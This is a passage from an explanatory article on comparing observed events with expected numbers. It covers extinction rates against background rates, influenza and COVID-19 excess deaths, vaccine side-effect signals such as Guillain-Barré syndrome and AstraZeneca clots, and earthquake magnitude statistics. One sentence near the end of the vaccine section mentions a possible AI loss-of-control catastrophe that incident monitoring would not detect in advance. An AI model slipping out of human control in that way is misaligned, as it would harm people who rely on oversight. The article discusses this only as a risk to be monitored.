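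Ceballos, Ehrlich and colleagues (2015), in *Accelerated modern human–induced species losses*, deliberately chose a high background rate to make their test harder to pass. They rounded the mammal figure of 1.8 up to 2 E/MSY and applied it to all vertebrates. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, had assessed 39,223 vertebrate species. Over the 114 years from 1900, this gives about 4.5 million species-years and a baseline of 9 extinctions. IUCN listed 198 species as extinct since 1900, or 477 with those that were possibly extinct or survived only in captivity or cultivation. The same counts give very different ratios if the background rate is lower:

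| Background rate (E/MSY) | Extinctions expected since 1900 | Ratio for 198 extinctions | Ratio for 477 extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9 | 22 | 53 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 44 | 107 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 443 | 1,067 |

Lowering the assumed background rate from 2 to 0.1 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY) multiplies the ratio of observed to expected extinctions by 20, but raises the difference between them only from 468 species to about 477. When the baseline is close to zero, small disagreements about it greatly change the ratio but have almost no effect on the number of extra extinctions.

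The comparison also depends on the period used for the background rate. Andermann and colleagues found that mammals are dying out about 1,700 times faster than they were 126,000 years ago. Their model gives a rate of 0.04 E/MSY for that time and 62 for today. If the fossil average of 1.8 were used instead, today's rate would be about 34 times background.

### Rates over centuries and over millions of years

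Extinctions are unevenly spread over time, so rates measured over short periods are more extreme. With about 5,570 mammal species, one extinction in a year gives a rate of about 180 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), while a year without any gives zero. Barnosky and colleagues found a maximum of 693 E/MSY for single years in the past millennium, which corresponds to about four extinctions, but only 24 E/MSY for the millennium as a whole. For intervals shorter than 1,000 years, the most common rate was zero. Comparing a bad century with a million-year average would therefore show an excess even if nothing unusual had happened.

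Measured extinction rates can depend on the length of the interval, so researchers calculated mammal extinction rates over intervals from one year to 25 million years and compared recent rates with the normal variation for intervals of the same length. Recent rates were still higher than normal variation would explain. The comparison has a gap because geologists cannot date extinctions between about 50,000 and 1 million years ago precisely enough. The upper limit of normal variation is also uncertain for short intervals.

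Another of their calculations does not depend on that limit. Mammals lost 80 species in the past 500 years, a rate of about 29 E/MSY. A million years contains 2,000 periods of 500 years. If the average rate over all of them was 1.8 E/MSY, at most 126 (6.3%) could have had a rate as high as the recent one, even if no mammal species went extinct in the rest. If the average was 0.4 E/MSY, the maximum is 28 periods (1.4%).

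The past 500 years are therefore unusual for mammals, but not necessarily unique. Hatfield, Allen and colleagues explain in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* that the fossil record can rarely distinguish events less than hundreds of thousands of years apart. Many researchers now think past extinctions came in short pulses, which would look like long, mild rises in such coarse data. Ceballos and Ehrlich told CNN that species are disappearing faster than at any other point in the last million years. That may be true, but it is much harder to establish than that the current rate is above average.

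### The argument for a sixth mass extinction

Barnosky and colleagues define a mass extinction as the loss of more than 75% of species in a geologically short time, typically under 2 million years. On that definition, the argument that one has begun runs as follows:

1. Species are dying out much faster than the background rate.
2. Their rate of extinction will persist or rise.
3. If it does, about 75% of species will disappear in a geologically short time.

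Some of the disagreement is about how to define a mass extinction. Hatfield and colleagues note that only three of the five accepted mass extinctions stand out by the size of their losses alone, while one analysis of marine genera found at least 18 intervals that might qualify. *A Sixth Mass Extinction?* adds that the five are the largest drops in the marine fossil record, which makes them an awkward standard for vertebrates. However, the premises are about how many species will die out, and changing the threshold would not change that number.

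### Species that nobody has assessed

There is little doubt that vertebrates are going extinct faster than the background rate. Ceballos and colleagues found 22 times the expected number of extinctions since 1900, even when they used the highest background rate and counted only confirmed extinctions. But vertebrates are a small minority of species, and IUCN has assessed only about 7.5% of known plants and animals, according to Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025).

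In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) examined all 22,760 genera in which the IUCN had assessed at least one species. They found that 102 genera, or 0.45%, had died out since 1500. These included 37 bird genera and 21 mammal genera, 1.6% of the genera in each group, compared with 0.17% of assessed plant genera and 0.16% of assessed insect genera. They argue that a mass extinction should be widespread across life, and that recent extinctions are concentrated in two groups of modest size.

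Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine had objected to an earlier article by the same pair, which compared known extinctions with the total number of known species. Biologists have evaluated roughly 6,000 mollusc species and found about 300 of them extinct, or 5%. Dividing by all known molluscs counts tens of thousands of unevaluated species as survivors. In *The Sixth Mass Extinction* (2022), Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine put the losses of the past 500 years at 150,000 to 260,000 of about 2 million known species, equivalent to 150 to 260 E/MSY. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* cites the estimate but cautions that its upper end may be too high.

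Extrapolating from the assessed species is reasonable only if they are typical. In their later study, which divided by assessed genera, Wiens and Saban found signs that they are not. In 32 insect genera, IUCN had assessed only extinct species, although those genera also contained living ones, sometimes hundreds. If biologists tend to assess extinct insects first, the assessed sample exaggerates the loss. Undescribed species could bias the count the other way, because they tend to have small ranges, which makes them vulnerable. Pimm, Jenkins and colleagues found considerably higher extinction rates among species described after 1900 than among those described earlier.

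Estimates of recent extinctions are very uncertain even for a single country. *This is the way the world ends* estimates that Australia has lost 9,111 species of land and freshwater invertebrates since European colonisation, with plausible bounds of 1,465 and 56,828. Nobody has counted most of these losses directly, so the estimate combines a calculation based on the extinction rate of other Australian species with one based on the rate for invertebrates elsewhere.

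### Whether the rate will persist

An influential 2023 study by Ceballos and Ehrlich reported that extinctions of vertebrate genera were "rapidly accelerating". Wiens and Saban object that it plotted the cumulative number of extinctions, which can never fall, and divided time only into centuries. When they counted by decade instead, the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s had the most extinctions, and the rate has declined since.

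In the 2015 study, confirmed extinctions of vertebrate species were 8 times the background rate since 1500 and 22 times since 1900. Extinctions could still have peaked early in the twentieth century, even though the higher average since 1900 seems to suggest a rising rate. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, describes a later analysis by Saban and Wiens of 912 species extinctions, which also found a peak about 100 years ago in plants, arthropods and land vertebrates.

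Recent decades are the hardest to judge because biologists wait before declaring a species extinct. Only 32 amphibian species have a confirmed extinction date since 1900, but the number rises to 146 when it includes those that are possibly extinct or extinct in the wild. To test whether this delay affects the trend for genera, Wiens and Saban added 37 possibly extinct genera to their count. This increased extinctions in the 1960s to 2000s, but the peak remained around 1900. They doubt that delays explain a decline lasting more than a century. They suggest that conservation has helped and that many of the most vulnerable genera are already extinct.

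Island endemics, which live nowhere else, make up 76% of the extinct genera but only about 20% of plant and animal species. Taken at face value, these shares mean that extinction has been about 13 times as frequent on islands as elsewhere. Invasive species such as rats and pigs were the main cause of the island extinctions, whereas most species threatened today live on the mainland and are losing their habitat. Saban and Wiens found that past extinctions in a group of species only weakly predicted its current risk.

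Many island birds died out before written records began, and researchers have found no bones from some of them. Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023), in *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, modelled how the number of extinct birds known from fossils depends on an archipelago's environment and on how thoroughly researchers have searched it. They then estimated how many extinctions would be known if researchers had studied every archipelago as thoroughly as New Zealand. They estimated that about 1,430 bird species, or about one in nine, have gone extinct in the past 126,000 years, and that 55% of these extinctions are undiscovered. The total is probably an underestimate, because the model assumes that there are no undiscovered extinctions on continents or since written records began.

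The extinction rate peaked around the year 1300, when people were settling Hawaii, New Zealand and other eastern Pacific islands. It reached about 160 E/MSY, or 80 times a background rate of 2. A record that begins in 1500 omits this wave, so the later extinctions look like a steady rise from a low level. It also omits the fall in the rate after the peak. Had the peak rate continued from 1500 to 2019, nearly 900 bird species would have died out, but the actual record contains about 225. Cooke and colleagues explain that extinctions slow once the vulnerable species have gone and the more resilient ones remain.

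The slowdown may not last. Some living species have already lost so much habitat, or so many individuals, that they will eventually die out even if conditions get no worse. Ecologists call these delayed losses an extinction debt. Cooke and colleagues cite one study that puts the present rate for birds at 217 E/MSY, including this debt, and another that predicts 698 E/MSY over the next century. The two studies imply 226 to 738 more bird extinctions over the next few hundred years. These forecasts depend on the condition of living species, which a count of past extinctions does not measure.

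### How long it would take to lose 75% of species

Suppose that the extinction rate does stay constant. The fraction of today's species still alive after t years is e^(−μt), where μ is the rate per species per year. It falls to 25% when t = ln(4)/μ, or about 1.39/μ. The background rate does not appear in this formula, so it makes no difference whether the current rate is 22 times background or 443 times. The time to a mass extinction depends on the current rate and on whether it continues:

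| Extinction rate | E/MSY | Years until 75% of species are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates since 1900, confirmed extinctions | 44 | 31,000 |
| Vertebrates since 1900, including possible extinctions and those in the wild | 107 | 13,000 |
| Birds, prediction for the next century cited by Cooke and colleagues | 698 | 2,000 |
| Mammals, projection for 2100 by Andermann and colleagues | 1,178 | 1,200 |

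All of these periods are short by geological standards. New species typically take at least hundreds of thousands of years to evolve, so they could not replace the losses in time. At 1.8 E/MSY, by contrast, 75% of today's mammal species would disappear in about 770,000 years, and new ones would normally replace them.

Even the low figures from Wiens and Saban imply an eventual mass extinction if the process behind them continues. At the average pace since 1500, it would take about 60,000 years to lose 40% of assessed genera, the share that died out at the end of the Cretaceous. The loss of only 0.45% so far is therefore weak evidence against the third premise. Their objection to the second premise is stronger, because extinctions caused largely by rats and pigs on islands may be a poor guide to the fate of insects and plants on continents.

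A single average rate can also mislead when some species are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose 20% of species live on islands and die out 13 times as fast as the rest. If the overall rate starts at 100 E/MSY, the island rate is about 380 and the mainland rate about 29. The formula for a single constant rate predicts a 75% loss after 14,000 years. That loss would still be a mass extinction, but it would take about 40,000 years, almost three times as long as predicted, because the overall rate would fall as the island species disappeared, even if the threats stayed the same.

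Warnings of a mass extinction within a few centuries come from a different calculation. Barnosky and colleagues calculated what would happen if every threatened species died out within 100 years and losses then continued at the same rate. Amphibians would lose 75% of their species in about 240 years, mammals in 330 and birds in 540. If only the critically endangered species died out in that century, the three groups would take about 890 to 2,270 years to lose 75% of their species. If all the threatened species took 500 years to die out, the same loss would take about 1,200 to 2,690 years.

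Barnosky and colleagues present these as hypothetical scenarios, and the fastest is extreme. It assumes that every threatened species will die out within a century, although IUCN's "vulnerable" category, the lowest of its three threatened categories, requires only roughly a 10% chance of extinction in that time. It also assumes that species not now threatened would then die out just as quickly. In the groups that IUCN had fully assessed, at most about 1% of species had died out in historical times, while 20 to 43% were threatened. The paper concluded that recent losses did not yet qualify as a mass extinction, but that losing the critically endangered species would put the world on course for one.

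Hatfield and colleagues compare total losses instead of rates. They conclude that extinctions caused by people since about 130,000 years ago fall far short of those 66 million years ago. The human-caused losses have probably exceeded those in most later extinction events, though perhaps not the one 34 million years ago, when the climate cooled.

Although Wiens rejects the claim that a mass extinction is under way, he told Science News that climate change could eliminate 30 or 40% of all species in the next 100 years. This would require an average rate of about 3,600 to 5,100 E/MSY, or 36 to 51 times the modern rate of 100. Yet Saban and Wiens found no evidence that climate change had increased extinctions over the past 200 years. If Wiens is right about the coming century, the extinction record would have given almost no warning of these losses, no matter how far the recorded rate exceeds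 the background rate.

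## Excess deaths and vaccine side effects measured against expected numbers

In countries with good civil registers, officials record deaths within days or weeks, so epidemiologists can compare the death count with the number expected while an epidemic is still going on. They have studied influenza this way since at least the 1930s.

### Serfling's baseline for influenza deaths

Death certificates are a poor guide to how many people influenza kills, because doctors seldom test for the virus and many patients die of pneumonia well after the infection began. Of the 33,220 death certificates that mentioned pneumonia or influenza in New South Wales, Australia, from 2002 to 2007, only 120 mentioned influenza (Muscatello, Morton and colleagues, 2008, *Prospective surveillance of excess mortality due to influenza in New South Wales*).

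In 1963 Robert Serfling of the CDC published a method that does not depend on the diagnosis. He took pneumonia and influenza deaths together, estimated how many to expect at each time of year without an epidemic, and treated the rest as excess. Muscatello and colleagues use a version that predicts the share of all deaths in week t that involve pneumonia or influenza:

expected share = A + Bt + Ct² + D sin(2πt/52.18) + E cos(2πt/52.18)

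A is the starting level. The terms in t and t² are the trend, which allows for slow changes such as better treatment. The sine and cosine terms are the seasonal part, which repeats every 52.18 weeks, or one year. A sine term alone would always peak on the same date, so the cosine term is needed to fit the timing of the winter peak. Together they make a single wave that rises √(D² + E²) above the trend and falls equally far below it. A regression finds the values of A to E that best fit several years of past data.

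The years used to estimate the baseline include epidemics, which would raise it and make the next epidemic look smaller. Serfling removed past epidemics by hand. A later study, *Influenza Epidemics in the United States, France, and Australia, 1972–1997*, left out the 25% of weeks with the highest death rates. This method is easier to repeat, but in mild years it can also discard ordinary winter weeks. Muscatello and colleagues kept every week and gave the extreme ones less weight. They also fitted the model only to data from before the current year, so that an epidemic could not raise its own baseline.

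The last step is to set a threshold for calling an epidemic. Deaths vary from week to week even without an epidemic, and the standard error measures how far past weeks typically were from the fitted curve. Serfling set his threshold 1.64 standard errors above the baseline. If the variation follows a normal distribution, about 5% of ordinary weeks will exceed this, or two to three weeks a year, so he required two consecutive weeks above it before calling an epidemic. If ordinary weeks were independent, that would happen by chance about once in eight years. False alarms are more common than this because a cold spell can raise deaths for several weeks running.

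The method still requires some judgement. *Determinants of Influenza Mortality Trends* describes a version that fits the baseline to the summer months, when little influenza circulates. The estimated number of influenza deaths then depends on which months count as summer, and it can be negative.

### Early warning and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more epidemics and also produces more false alarms. Muscatello and colleagues measured this by comparing weeks above the threshold with laboratory reports of influenza:

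| Threshold (standard errors above the baseline) | Share of influenza-season weeks above it | False-alarm weeks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45% | 8 |
| 1.2 | 23% | 5 |
| 1.5 | 16% | 2 |

They preferred 1.2, which clearly flagged five of the six influenza seasons for at least one week each. But influenza seasons made up only about 57 of the roughly 306 weeks in the study. At these rates, there would be about 13 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be false. Health officials can do better by using other information, such as the time of year. All six seasons fell between June and October, so officials have good reason to doubt an alarm in January.

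Even a very sensitive threshold gives a late warning. Death records took a median of 15 days to reach the health department, and patients had caught the infection some time before dying. Influenza could have been spreading for several weeks by the time the records arrived.

### Excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic

Countries had reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) by the end of 2021. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimated 14.83 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, 2.74 times the number reported.

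The excess covers deaths from all causes, so it includes people who died of COVID-19 without a test, those whose death certificates gave another cause, and those who died because hospitals were full. Epidemiologists can also estimate excess deaths for pandemics that predate such tests. The 1918 influenza killed about 1% of the world's population by this measure, compared with 0.06% for COVID-19 in 2020 and 0.13% in 2021.

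Excess death figures don't separate deaths by cause, so the figure for Armenia in 2020 includes deaths from a war. In other countries, lockdowns and mild influenza seasons kept deaths from other causes below the baseline, which offset some of the deaths from COVID-19. New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected over the two years, although some people there died of COVID-19.

Only 100 of WHO's 194 member states, including 6 of 47 in its Africa region, had national monthly death counts to compare with a baseline. For most of the rest, WHO predicted deaths from variables such as test results, income and temperature. For India, it extrapolated from 17 of the 36 states and territories and estimated 4.74 million excess deaths, the most of any country, with an interval from 3.31 to 6.45 million.

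*Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* puts excess deaths for the two years at 15.86 million, only 7% more than WHO's estimate. The two differ more on 2020 alone, for which WHO estimated 4.47 million and the other study 5.89 million, with 95% intervals that do not overlap. Each interval covers the uncertainty within one model but not the added uncertainty from the choice of model.

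### The revision of Germany's figure

WHO first estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany (interval 161,000 to 229,000). It later revised this to 122,000 (interval 101,000 to 143,000) because it had changed the baseline. The number of people who had died during the pandemic was not in dispute.

WHO had judged Germany's death counts for 2016 to 2018 to be incomplete and scaled them up, which made deaths seem to dip in 2019. It then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, which followed the dip and continued downwards into 2020 and 2021. This made the baseline too low and the estimate of excess deaths too high. Msemburi and colleagues replaced the spline with a straight line through the unadjusted counts. A spline through those counts would have given a similar answer, so most of the error came from fitting a flexible curve to data with an artificial dip in the last year.

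Sweden's estimate, by contrast, rose from 11,300 to 13,400. WHO had unnecessarily adjusted Sweden's low death count for 2019, and removing that adjustment lowered the baseline.

Excess deaths are a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in the baseline can change the excess a great deal. A little over 900,000 people normally die in Germany each year, so the revision changed the two-year baseline by only about 4%, but it removed 37% of the excess. A forecaster who sees a modest excess should ask how much the baseline would have to rise for it to disappear. For Germany, even the revised excess would disappear only if the baseline were about 6 or 7% higher. CDC's *Update on Excess Deaths Associated with the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Rossen, Branum and colleagues, 2021) gave a range for the United States of 545,600 to 660,200 excess deaths up to February 2021, which is more honest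 than giving a single number.

### Swine flu vaccination in 1976

Excess deaths, those above the expected number, show how much harm a known hazard has done. In vaccine safety, the same comparison with expected numbers can reveal a harm that nobody knew about because it was too rare to appear in clinical trials.

In February 1976 an influenza virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey. The federal government decided to vaccinate the whole population, and clinics vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, in people who had received the vaccine. Some cases would have occurred without the vaccine. Sencer and Millar (2006), two insiders, recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*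 that officials had to ask whether there were more cases than expected, and if so, whether the increase was real or the result of looking harder for cases.

Most epidemiologists concluded that there was an excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The government stopped the campaign on December 16, partly because the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix, so the vaccine had no benefit to outweigh the risk. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives the 1976 relative risk as 7.6, or about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. For 45 million people, that would be about 450 extra cases. No problem had appeared in the field trials before the campaign, which were the largest ever for an influenza vaccine.

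### Publishing the expected numbers first

When countries prepared to vaccinate against another swine influenza in 2009, health officials expected people to blame the vaccine for every case of Guillain-Barré syndrome that followed it. Just as the campaigns were starting, Black, Eskola and colleagues (2009) estimated how many medical events would follow vaccination by coincidence, in *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety*. Among 10 million vaccinated people in the UK, they expected 21.5 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and 5.75 sudden deaths within six weeks of vaccination. Among a million vaccinated pregnant women, they expected 397 miscarriages within a day.

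In 2006, Israeli authorities had no such expected numbers to consult when they interrupted an influenza vaccination campaign because four people had died within 24 hours of being vaccinated. The patients were old and ill, and about 20 deaths would have been expected by chance in such a population in that time.

Researchers can also use expected numbers to work out in advance which harms a campaign could detect. If the 2009 vaccine had been as harmful as the one from 1976, 10 million vaccinations would have added about 100 cases to the 21.5 expected by coincidence, an obvious increase. One extra case per million would have raised the expected total to only 31.5, and even if the vaccine added no risk, chance would produce 32 or more cases about 2% of the time. Deeks, Lim and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario*, made similar estimates for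 their province, covering both the coincidental cases and the additional ones to expect if the vaccine carried a risk.

A background rate is only valid for the population it came from. Black and colleagues list a rate of 10.13 per 100,000 person-years for Guillain-Barré syndrome and related conditions in Finnish men aged 65 or over, and 4.57 in British men of about the same age. If Finland had used the British rate, a harmless vaccine would have appeared to double the risk.

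The expected number of cases also depends on the season. An infection precedes about two thirds of Guillain-Barré cases, and the 2009 vaccinations took place while influenza was circulating. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines* studied 303 patients in seven European countries, comparing the 42 days after vaccination with other periods for the same patients. The syndrome was 3.5 times as frequent in those 42 days, but only 2.0 times as frequent after adjusting for the time of year.

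### The AstraZeneca vaccine and blood clots

In late February 2021, several groups of doctors reported patients who had blood clots in unusual places and low platelet levels after receiving the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. Norway, Denmark and several other countries suspended its use in March. The vaccine's large trials had shown no major severe side effects.

Pottegård and colleagues (2021), in *Arterial events, venous thromboembolism, thrombocytopenia, and bleeding after vaccination with Oxford-AstraZeneca ChAdOx1-S*, used health registers to follow 281,264 people in Denmark and Norway for 28 days after their first dose. They compared hospital contacts with rates in the two countries' general populations before the pandemic, adjusted for age and sex. They found 7 cases of cerebral venous thrombosis, a clot in the veins that drain the brain, which was 20.25 times the expected number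 of about 0.346.

Under the Poisson model, when the expected count is m, the chance of exactly k cases is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For m = 0.346 and k = 7, this is 0.708 × 0.000594 / 5,040, or about 8.3 in 100 million. Adding the chances of 8, 9 and more cases brings it to 8.7 in 100 million, or about 1 in 12 million.

This is the probability of so many cases if the baseline is right and the vaccine has no effect, not the probability that the vaccine is harmless. If the true baseline were three times as high, the probability of so many cases would be about 1 in 10,000, which is still small but more than a thousand times larger.

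A very small Poisson probability makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the expected number may still come from a bad comparison. In the same study, only 15 of the vaccinated people died, compared with 44 expected. The Poisson probability of so few deaths is about 1 in 2.5 million, but the vaccine could not plausibly have prevented two thirds of all deaths within a month. Most of the vaccinated people were health and social care workers, who have to be fairly healthy to do their jobs, so the general population was the wrong baseline for deaths.

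That explanation is weak for the clots, because healthier people would be expected to have fewer of them. The bias probably hid part of the excess. In an editorial published with the study, Perera and Fletcher note that a comparison with data from during the pandemic gave similar results. *Analysis of Thromboembolic and Thrombocytopenic Events After the AZD1222, BNT162b2, and MRNA-1273 COVID-19 Vaccines in 3 Nordic Countries* later found the association again by comparing different periods in the same people's lives, which removes lasting differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

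The risk to any one person was low, at about 2.5 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinations. Perera and Fletcher cite an estimate of 4.3 cases per 100,000 COVID-19 infections and consider the vaccine a good choice for people who would otherwise catch the disease.

### Checking the data repeatedly

Safety monitors check the data during a vaccination campaign, sometimes every week, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor compares each week's cases with that week's baseline and raises the alarm at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Checking a running total causes fewer false alarms, because successive totals share most of their data. Even so, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level give about a 14% chance of a false alarm, and twenty give about 25%.

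The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned checks. With twenty checks, each uses a 0.25% level, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This is stricter than necessary for a running total. Sequential tests instead set a limit that the total has only a 5% chance of ever crossing during the monitoring period if the vaccine has no effect.

Either correction delays the discovery of real harm. With an expected count of 0.346, two cases raise an alarm at the 5% level, but it takes four at the 0.25% level. The seven Danish and Norwegian cases would remain significant after almost any correction. Even if they were the most extreme result from 10,000 checks, the corrected probability would be below 1 in 1,000.

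Checking many places or many diseases also produces false alarms. Black and colleagues cite a finding that in 55% of California's census tracts, at least one type of cancer will appear significantly raised by chance at the 1% level. About 80 independent tests per tract would produce that percentage. A monitor who looks for dozens of possible side effects in each age group every week needs to count all these comparisons.

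None of this corrects a biased baseline. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested the comparison on several health databases and found that it missed fewer than 10% of real effects. But without adjustments, it gave false positives in up to 100% of tests in some scenarios, compared with the intended 5%. Adjusting for age and sex, and measuring the background rate from the time of a healthcare visit, reduced this to around 50%. Most associations were also exaggerated and unstable in the first few months of a vaccination campaign, when officials most want an answer.

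### Publicity, under-reporting and case definitions

The comparison works only if investigators find cases equally well in both groups. Otherwise,

measured ratio = true ratio × (share of cases found after vaccination / share found in the baseline)

Suppose a vaccine is harmless, but news coverage prompts doctors to find 90% of the cases that follow it, while the baseline comes from a period with less coverage, when they found 45%. The measured ratio of observed to expected cases is 2. Suppose instead that a vaccine makes a disorder four times as common, but doctors report only 10% of cases, and the baseline comes from hospital records that contain all of them. The measured ratio is then 0.4, so the harmful vaccine appears protective.

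Under-reporting is a particular problem for passive systems, which wait for doctors or patients to send in reports. Most vaccine safety monitoring in Ontario worked this way, according to *Demonstration of background rates of three conditions of interest*. Publicity affects these systems too. In 1976, manufacturers refused to release their vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits. Sencer and Millar think this persuaded the public that something was wrong with the vaccine and led people to blame it for any illness that followed.

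Large ratios are easier to trust. If differences in reporting alone explained the 20-fold excess of brain clots, the Danish and Norwegian baseline must have omitted about 19 of every 20 cases of a life-threatening condition. The study's ratio of 1.23 for bleeding could easily come from closer attention to vaccinated people, as Pottegård and colleagues acknowledge.

Studies of later influenza vaccines mostly report small ratios. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* cites combined estimates of 1.15 and 1.22 for Guillain-Barré syndrome. *Pharmacovigilance-based 12-year post-marketing safety analysis of quadrivalent influenza vaccines in children* found a reporting ratio of 1.71 in US reports and attributed it mostly to enhanced reporting. That may be right, but the reports alone cannot distinguish enhanced reporting from a small real effect.

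Doctors can also apply a diagnosis more loosely to people they know were vaccinated. *Association of COVID-19 vaccines ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 with major venous, arterial, or thrombocytopenic events* warns that estimates from case reports may be biased for this reason. Investigators therefore need to set the case definition before they count cases, and use the same definition for the vaccinated group and the comparison group. The European study of the 2009 vaccines used an existing definition from the Brighton Collaboration, an international group of vaccine safety researchers.

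A fixed definition also prevents investigators from choosing the category that gives the most striking result. In the Danish and Norwegian data, clots in veins overall were about twice as common as expected, while the 7 clots in the brain were 20 times the expected number. The earlier case reports had already pointed to clots of this kind. If nobody had suspected them beforehand, and the investigators had picked them out from dozens of categories because the ratio was high, they would have had to correct for every category they examined. But a broad category chosen in advance can dilute a rare harm until it can't be detected.

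### Before the first case

When the expected count is close to zero, a few cases are enough to reveal a new hazard. In August 1976, doctors in Pennsylvania reported deaths among men who had attended an American Legion convention. Within two days, laboratory tests had ruled out influenza. The cause was Legionnaires' disease, which was then unknown. Doctors didn't need a statistical model to detect the hazard, but they detected it only after people became ill.

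For the AstraZeneca vaccine, an excess of 2.5 brain clots per 100,000 vaccinations means an average of one extra case per 40,000. By the rule of three, about 120,000 people had to be vaccinated for a 95% chance of at least one extra case. Until then, a record with no cases could set an upper limit on the risk, but it could not show that brain clots were the side effect to look for. Sencer and Millar drew the same lesson from 1976, that some adverse reactions become apparent only when many people are exposed.

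Waiting for cases to exceed the expected number is acceptable for vaccines because each case harms one patient, and officials can stop a campaign before most of the possible harm has occurred. This method is much less useful if the first case is a catastrophe. Excess deaths revealed the scale of COVID-19 only after millions had died, and estimating the chance of a pandemic larger than any on record requires data on the sizes of earlier ones. Comparing AI incidents with the amount of AI use has the same limitation. It could show that a known type of incident has become more frequent, or that a new type has appeared, but a loss-of-control catastrophe with no earlier cases would not show up as an excess until it happened.

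## Estimating rare large events from frequent small ones

Earthquakes of magnitude 6 are roughly ten times as common as those of magnitude 7, which are roughly ten times as common as those of magnitude 8. Seismologists use this regularity to estimate how often very large earthquakes strike places where nobody has recorded one. Epidemiologists have tried the same with epidemics.

### The Gutenberg-Richter relation

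Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described the pattern with a formula:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or more. The constant a sets the overall level of activity, and b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases. In most regions b is close to 1.

Suppose a region has ten earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more each year. Then log₁₀ N is 1 when M is 6, so if b is 1, a must be 7. For magnitude 9 the formula gives 7 − 9 = −2, which is 0.01 per year, or one per century. A small error in b matters a great deal over three units of magnitude:

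| b | Earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more for each one of magnitude 9 or more | Average interval between magnitude 9 earthquakes | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 50 years | 63% |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 100 years | 39% |
| 1.1 | 2,000 | 200 years | 22% |

With enough data, seismologists can measure b more precisely than this. *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) uses 34 years of records, containing 425 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more, from the zone that runs from Japan through the Kuril Islands to Kamchatka. Its estimate of b works out to 0.92 ± 0.06. An error of 0.06 changes the estimated rate of magnitude 9 earthquakes by a factor of about 1.5, which is tolerable for most purposes. The more serious danger is that the formula may stop working somewhere between the sizes in the data and the size being forecast.

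### Why there must be a largest size

The formula must fail above some magnitude, because it implies that earthquakes release an unlimited amount of seismic moment, and moving plates can supply only a finite amount each year. Seismic moment is a measure of an earthquake's size, equal to the area of fault that slips multiplied by the average distance it slips and the stiffness of the rock. It grows about 32 times with each unit of magnitude. If b is 1, magnitude 8 earthquakes are a tenth as common as magnitude 7 ones, but each releases about 32 times as much moment, so together they release about three times as much. Magnitude 9 earthquakes would release about three times as much again, and the formula sets no limit on this growth.

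The crudest remedy is to cut the distribution off at a maximum magnitude. Kagan and Jackson prefer a gradual taper, because they see no scientific evidence that any published maximum is really the largest possible. In the tapered form,

rate = Gutenberg-Richter rate × e^(−S/C)

where S is the seismic moment of the earthquake and C is the "corner" moment. At the corner magnitude, the rate is 37% of what the plain formula gives. Half a unit below it, the taper hardly matters, with the rate still at 84%. Half a unit above, the rate is only 0.4%.

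Researchers in other fields often use the generalized Pareto distribution. It describes how far events exceed some high threshold u:

P(size above x, given that it is above u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets the shape. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible size, at u − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the probability declines exponentially with size. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law, and at large sizes each tenfold increase in size divides the probability by about 10^(1/ξ). The Gutenberg-Richter relation with b = 1 is a power law in seismic moment, with ξ = 1.5.

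This distribution is useful because mathematicians have proved that, for a wide range of processes, events above a high enough threshold approximately follow it, however the smaller events are distributed. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) points out that Dutch engineers used the theory to decide how high to build dykes. But the theory doesn't specify which threshold is high enough, and a higher threshold leaves fewer events for estimating ξ.

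### The earthquake Japan did not plan for

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake of about magnitude 9.1 struck off Tohoku, the north-eastern part of Japan's main island. The tsunami overtopped 10-metre seawalls and cut the power that cooled the Fukushima nuclear reactors. Nearly 20,000 people died. Japan's official hazard map had put the largest earthquake expected there at about magnitude 7.7, which has less than a hundredth of the seismic moment of the 2011 earthquake. Most other published estimates lay between 7 and 8.5.

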